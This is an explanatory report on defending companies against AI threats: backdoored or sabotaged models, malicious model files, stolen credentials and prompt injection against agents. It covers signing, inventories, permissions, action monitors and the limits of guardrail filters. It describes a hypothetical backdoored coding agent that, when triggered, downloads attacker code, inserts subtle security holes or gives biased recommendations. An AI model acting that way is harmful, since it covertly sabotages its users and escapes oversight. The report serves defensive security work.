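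RAND's level 2 assumes no insider threat, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders deserved serious attention but disagreed more about what states could do.

RAND's levels cover only theft, so they don't show where sabotage should rank. SecurityWeek points out that an attacker might alter weights without stealing them, for example to disrupt a factory that relies on the model. Sabotage is a greater risk for a frontier developer than for most companies, because one backdoored checkpoint could reach all its customers.

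Ranking threats by expected yearly loss can give a different order from ranking them by likelihood. Expected yearly loss is the chance of an attack in a given year multiplied by its cost. In an invented example, a frontier developer puts the chance of weight theft at 2% and its cost at $1 billion, the chance of a sabotaged release at 0.5% and its cost at $2 billion, and the chance of an ordinary credential theft at 20% and its cost at $10 million. The expected losses are $20 million, $10 million and $2 million respectively, so credential theft ranks last even though it is the most likely.

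This method relies on small probabilities that nobody can check. If the chance of weight theft were 0.1%, its expected loss would be $1 million and it would fall below credential theft in the ranking.

Ordinary companies can still attract determined attackers. No Starch Press describes a criminal network that set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to break into guests' computers over its Wi-Fi. Almost a year after the chief executive of a mining company stayed there, the criminals used the executive's email account to order transfers worth millions of dollars. They wanted money, though, and did not need to attack a machine-learning model.

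### What practitioners say they worry about

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who had also worked on Microsoft's 2019 guidance, published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Data poisoning worried them most, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Prompt injection was not one of the choices because chatbots and agents were not yet in wide use.

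Six years later, prompts and agents dominate the lists, but OWASP's contributors don't agree on the order. OWASP's Top 10 for agents puts goal hijacking first. The AIVSS list, which ranks risks by how severe experts think they are, puts tool misuse first and goal manipulation last. The disagreement may be partly about labels, since AIVSS counts some hidden prompts as tool misuse. AIVSS ranks supply-chain risk eighth and includes model poisoning only as one of several ways to manipulate an agent's goals.

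RAND's 2024 interviews covered a different group of 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six people who worked on information security for governments. They gave similar answers about ordinary digital break-ins but very different ones about bribery, physical access and compromised suppliers. Most agreed that they were highly uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

These sources draw on different people's answers to different questions, so they can't show how far opinion has moved. Poisoning's fall from first place is probably real, because agents have given attackers an easier way to change what a model does. Practitioners may still think poisoning is as dangerous as they did in 2020.

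### A ranking for the example company

The example company can rank its own threats by expected yearly loss. All the figures below are invented, and a real company would have to replace them with its own:

| Threat | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential or malicious package | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Prompt injection against the agent | 15% | $800,000 | $120,000 |
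| Model file that runs malicious code | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | 0.5% | $3 million | $15,000 |
| Theft of the fine-tuned weights | 2% | $300,000 | $6,000 |

The backdoor ranks first because it would do the most damage. The company might take months to find it and would have to review all the code its agent had written. Prompt injection is the most likely attack but ranks second, on the assumption that many injections would do limited damage before someone noticed.

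The figure for backdoors is the least certain. If its cost stays at $3 million, the backdoor moves up the list as its yearly chance p rises:

- Below 0.2%, it comes last.
- Above about 1.3%, it passes the malicious model file.
- Above 4%, it passes prompt injection.
- Above about 6.7%, it comes first.

The company would therefore rank a backdoor first only if it thought one was more than 13 times as likely as the table shows. An increase to less than three times the table's figure would be enough to move it into third place.

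Better detectors could narrow the range. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a scan of 10,000 models finds no backdoors, and that the company downloads five random models a year. If the detector catches 90% of backdoors, the company's chance of getting a backdoored model is at most about 0.17%, which would put backdoors last. If it catches only 5%, the chance could be as high as 3%, which would put them third. But companies don't choose models at random, and an attacker would probably try to tamper with the ones they are most likely to download.

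## Which defences cover more than one threat

Some defences protect the example company against several threats at once. On the invented figures in its ranking, a perfect backdoor detector would save at most $15,000 a year, while a control that halved the losses from stolen credentials, prompt injection, malicious files and backdoors would save $187,500. The closest real controls, such as narrow permissions, are conventional, and people who hold the software view think such controls are enough. They are mostly right about attacks that end by running a command, but not about a model that does harm through what it writes.

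### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Users recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF (2025) describes a standard in which one signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. If someone later changes a weight or a chat template in the signed files, the check fails.

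A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since someone with the key signed them. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the publisher will unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every later signature check will pass. The malicious October version of LiteLLM also had a valid signature, because the attacker controlled the release system that signed it.

In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the tampering. The developer would have needed to sign each checkpoint with a key the saboteurs could not reach, and verify the signature before training resumed.

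Many people also run a file that the model's developer never signed, because a third party converted the weights to lower precision. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and validly sign the result. A user could catch this by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files. Volunteers and companies already check ordinary software this way, and more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, are identical when rebuilt.

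Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The format has no field for the compiler and its settings, which can change how numbers are rounded. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a widely used 4-bit format from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so converters could fix much of the problem. But an exact match only rules out tampering during the conversion, because an untampered conversion could carry over a backdoor already in the full-precision weights.

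A provenance record can list the data, base model and software used to make a file, but it is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. The Red Hat packages that Miasma infected, for example, had valid provenance signatures.

Publishers have been quicker to sign models than users have been to check the signatures. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, and OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually block models that fail the check. There seem to be no published figures on how many users verify signatures.

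### What an inventory is for

An accurate inventory shortens the search after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. When a hub flags a model, a company can use its inventory to quickly find every system that uses that model.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum set of entries for AI inventories, which it calls software bills of materials for AI. The entries include hashes of models and datasets, the origin of the data, and each model's lineage (the models it was made from). Lineage is especially useful because a company can use it to find models fine-tuned from a flagged model, which a search by hash would miss. The group considered but left out an entry for an agent's level of autonomy, which would help a company estimate the damage from a compromise. It also warned that an inventory is not sufficient unless it is linked to tools such as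 vulnerability scanners.

An inventory can only include what publishers disclose. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. All the inventories had the required fields, which mostly identify the model, but information about limitations and safety risks was sparse or missing. A company's inventory could therefore be formally complete but of little use to its security team in judging a model.

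IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) covers the organisations of 113 chief information security officers. It reports that 60% keep a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically recheck their AI inventory and only 21% have a dedicated inventory of the identities that software uses, such as service accounts. For a company with agents, this last inventory may be the most useful, since it can show which keys to cancel after a theft.

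### Controls on what an agent can do

Zeng and colleagues studied backdoors hidden in a few neurons, but much of their advice to users is ordinary security practice: limiting the agent's permissions, logging what it does and reviewing consequential actions.

Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only what its task requires. A malicious command can still damage the files inside and use any keys stored there, so isolation achieves little if the company also copies in its cloud keys.

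Permissions determine what each key can do. A key that can only read one repository cannot change it or open another. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a 2026 survey of 1,042 professionals in which 64% of organisations had agents in pilot or production. Of those, 12% had given agents privileged access to core systems.

A company can also limit outgoing connections to a list of approved addresses. The agent then can't download a program from the attacker's server or send keys there. It may still be able to leak a key through an approved service, for example by putting it in a public GitHub repository.

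Requiring approval lets a person stop an action before it happens, but reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them. Approval works better if the company requires it only for deployments, deletions and new outside connections. Logs that the agent can't edit help investigators find out when an attack began and what it affected, though they don't stop the attack. Only 31% of the organisations in the IANS survey log and monitor prompts.

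These controls don't depend on why the model issued a command. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version of this. Let H be a list of forbidden actions, and suppose a monitor sees every action before it takes effect and can stop it. The monitor follows one rule:

stop action a if a is in H; otherwise allow it

Checking each action at the point where it takes effect blocks every forbidden action and no others, whether the cause is a backdoor or a web page. No algorithm can correctly predict for every program whether it will take a forbidden action when it runs. A company should therefore put its controls where actions take effect, such as at the network connection, rather than rely on judging the text of a command, because a command like "run this script" doesn't show what the script does.

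### Nine defences against four threats

In the table, "prevents" means that the defence can stop the attack in the case described, not that it always will.

| Defence | Backdoor | Malicious file | Stolen credential | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and provenance | Prevents, if someone altered the weights after signing | Prevents, if someone swapped the file after signing | Does nothing: the thief's login is still valid | Does nothing: the text arrives while the model is running |
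| Inventories | Limits damage: the company can find affected systems | Limits damage: same reason | Limits damage, if the list includes keys | Does nothing: it does not cover incoming text |
| Isolation | Limits damage: commands reach fewer files | Limits damage: the code reaches fewer files | Does nothing: the thief can log in from elsewhere | Limits damage: commands reach fewer files |
| Narrow permissions | Limits damage: the agent's keys open less | Limits damage: the code finds weaker keys | Limits damage: the stolen key opens less | Limits damage: the agent's keys open less |
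| Outgoing connection limits | Limits damage: downloads and leaks can fail | Limits damage: same reason | Does nothing once the thief has the key | Limits damage: downloads and leaks can fail |
| Approval | Prevents, if a reviewer recognises a bad command | Does nothing: the code runs as the file opens | Limits damage, if the thief can't also approve | Prevents, if a reviewer recognises a bad command |
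| Logging | Limits damage: faster discovery | Limits damage: same reason | Limits damage: unusual logins show up | Limits damage: faster discovery |
| Data checks | Prevents, if they catch poison before training | Does nothing: the code is not in the training data | Does nothing: no data is involved | Does nothing: the attack needs no training |
| Weight audits | Prevents, if they catch the change before use | Does nothing: they examine numbers, not code | Does nothing: the model is unchanged | Does nothing: the model is unchanged |

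Narrow permissions and logging help against all four threats, while data checks and weight audits help against only one. Even there, data checks leave a large gap, because the example company can inspect the data it buys for fine-tuning but not the data used to train the model it downloads. Weight audits can be run on the downloaded model, but they miss some backdoors and raise false alarms. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model its publisher names, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while their attack changes a few weight vectors a lot.

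The table leaves out some narrower measures that are worth having. Loading weights only from safetensors files prevents the usual malicious-file attack, and keys that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them.

### A backdoored coding agent at the example company

Suppose the company's downloaded model has a backdoor with an ordinary file path as its trigger. When the path appears, the agent issues a command that downloads the attacker's program and runs it. The damage depends on what the company has allowed the agent to do. Each row below adds a restriction to those above it:

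| Restriction | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| None: open internet access, full control of the repositories and permanent cloud keys | Copy the code, log in to the cloud account later and replace the fine-tuned weights |
| The agent can connect only to approved addresses | The download fails, but a backdoor with a different command could delete files or misuse the cloud keys directly |
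| The cloud key works only in a test account and expires after an hour | Damage the test systems, or delete or change code |
| The agent works on a disposable copy of the code and can only propose changes | Ruin the session's work, or propose harmful changes |

The company bought the agent partly to deploy code, and the last two restrictions stop it from doing so. The company could instead give the production key to a separate deployment job that runs only after a person approves the change. That job must not share a cache with the agent or use anything else the agent can alter, or the company would repeat Cline's mistake.

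The deployment job still runs code that the agent wrote. If the backdoor adds a subtle security hole to that code instead of issuing a command, the agent needs no forbidden permission, the log shows an agent doing what the user asked, and the company itself deploys the vulnerable code.

A company has to treat code written by an agent as untrusted. Code review helps, but it has to catch every flawed change. If the agent proposes ten changes with security holes in a year and reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Code scanners and tests can lower that chance, particularly if the model that wrote the code doesn't also write the tests.

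Biased answers are even harder to detect, because no command runs and each answer may look like a reasonable opinion. A backdoored model could recommend the attacker's software package whenever a developer asks for a particular kind of tool, or describe a competitor's product as unsafe. Asking an unrelated model the same question might reveal the bias, but few people would do that for a routine choice.

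Conventional security can therefore contain a backdoor that runs commands about as well as it contains prompt injection. If a backdoor instead makes the model write insecure code or give biased answers, the company depends much more on choosing a trustworthy model and checking its work, so better methods for detecting backdoors would be most valuable there.

### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

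In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The agency concluded that companies should stop treating AI security as something they can finish.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers attacks through the prompt of a chatbot or agent. A policy defines which prompts are forbidden, and a "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved:

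1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless words. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so some forbidden prompt x is not the output of any of them. For that x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true.
2. Imagine a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then outputs that x.
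3. The program is short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it only has to store n, and even the number one million takes just 20 bits. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the accepted statement would be false. The checker can therefore never accept any of these statements, although some are true.

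Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but that inference needs a further step. The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing anything about program length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, though it would also make the model useless.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter on its output can block everything forbidden and pass everything else only if some algorithm can always tell whether a text is forbidden. No such algorithm exists for a rule like "no program that would delete the user's files". A filter that never misses such a program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

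*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. Under the paper's assumptions, such a defence can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The result does not cover human review, changes to the model, or filters that reject prompts without rewriting them.

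None of these proofs gives a failure rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter misses nothing and wrongly blocks as small a share of outputs as you like, although no general method can build one for every case. Real models also have length limits, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table, even if nobody could ever write it. Vassilev extends the proof to limited prompt lengths, but the extended proof can't rule out such a table.

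Vassilev also told NIST that some prompt could potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. That claim is too broad if it includes permissions, because no prompt can make an agent reveal a key it can't reach. The proof also doesn't cover stolen credentials or malicious files, which don't come through the prompt.

NIST recommends that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. This is sound advice because filters do fail. The first two measures mainly defend against prompt attacks, though Zeng and colleagues also suggest testing agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models. About 71% of the organisations in the IANS survey had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems.

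Preparing to recover helps with all four threats, but many companies have made little progress on it. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The example company would also have to cancel its agent's keys, because a thief could keep using them after the agent stopped.
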